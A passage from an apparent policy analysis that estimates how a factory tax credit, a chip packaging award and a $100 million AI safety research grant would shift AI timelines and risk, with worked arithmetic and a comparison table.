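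*Safety research grant.* If the world spends $500 million a year on AI safety research, a one-year grant of $100 million adds 20%. That equals 73 extra days of safety work if the new researchers are as productive as the existing ones, or 24 days if they are only a third as productive. Safer products might speed up the frontier by three days, which would reduce the 24 days to a net gain of 21. The risk then falls by 0.3 × 21 / 30.4 = 0.2 percentage points.

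That is several times the central effect of all the other subsidies, and in the opposite direction. The comparison overstates the grant's benefit a little, because a day's delay gives lawmakers time as well as researchers. The field might also struggle to absorb so much money in a year. But the grant would do more harm than good only if the new work were less than about 4% as productive as existing work.

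A better objection is that safer technology may encourage developers to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors may accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a developer who would have waited at a 10% risk might go ahead once a new technique cuts it to 5%. This is a reason to prefer grants for testing dangerous capabilities, which can give a developer cause to wait, over grants for techniques that mainly make release easier.

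| | Factory credit | Packaging award | Safety research grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Timeline effect | 37 minutes sooner | 6 hours sooner, plus any insurance | up to 3 days sooner |
| Safety work | 37 minutes lost | 6 hours lost, plus any insurance | about 21 days gained |
| Risk | slightly higher | slightly higher | lower |
| What would reverse the risk effect | a greater willingness to slow AI down | conditions that help control chips | very unproductive research, or developers taking bigger gambles |

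The government can negotiate conditions for the packaging award but not for the tax credit, an advantage that the estimates in hours don't include. If such conditions made a one-year slowdown even 0.1 percentage points more likely, the expected gain would be nine hours of safety work, more than the six hours lost because of the extra packaging.
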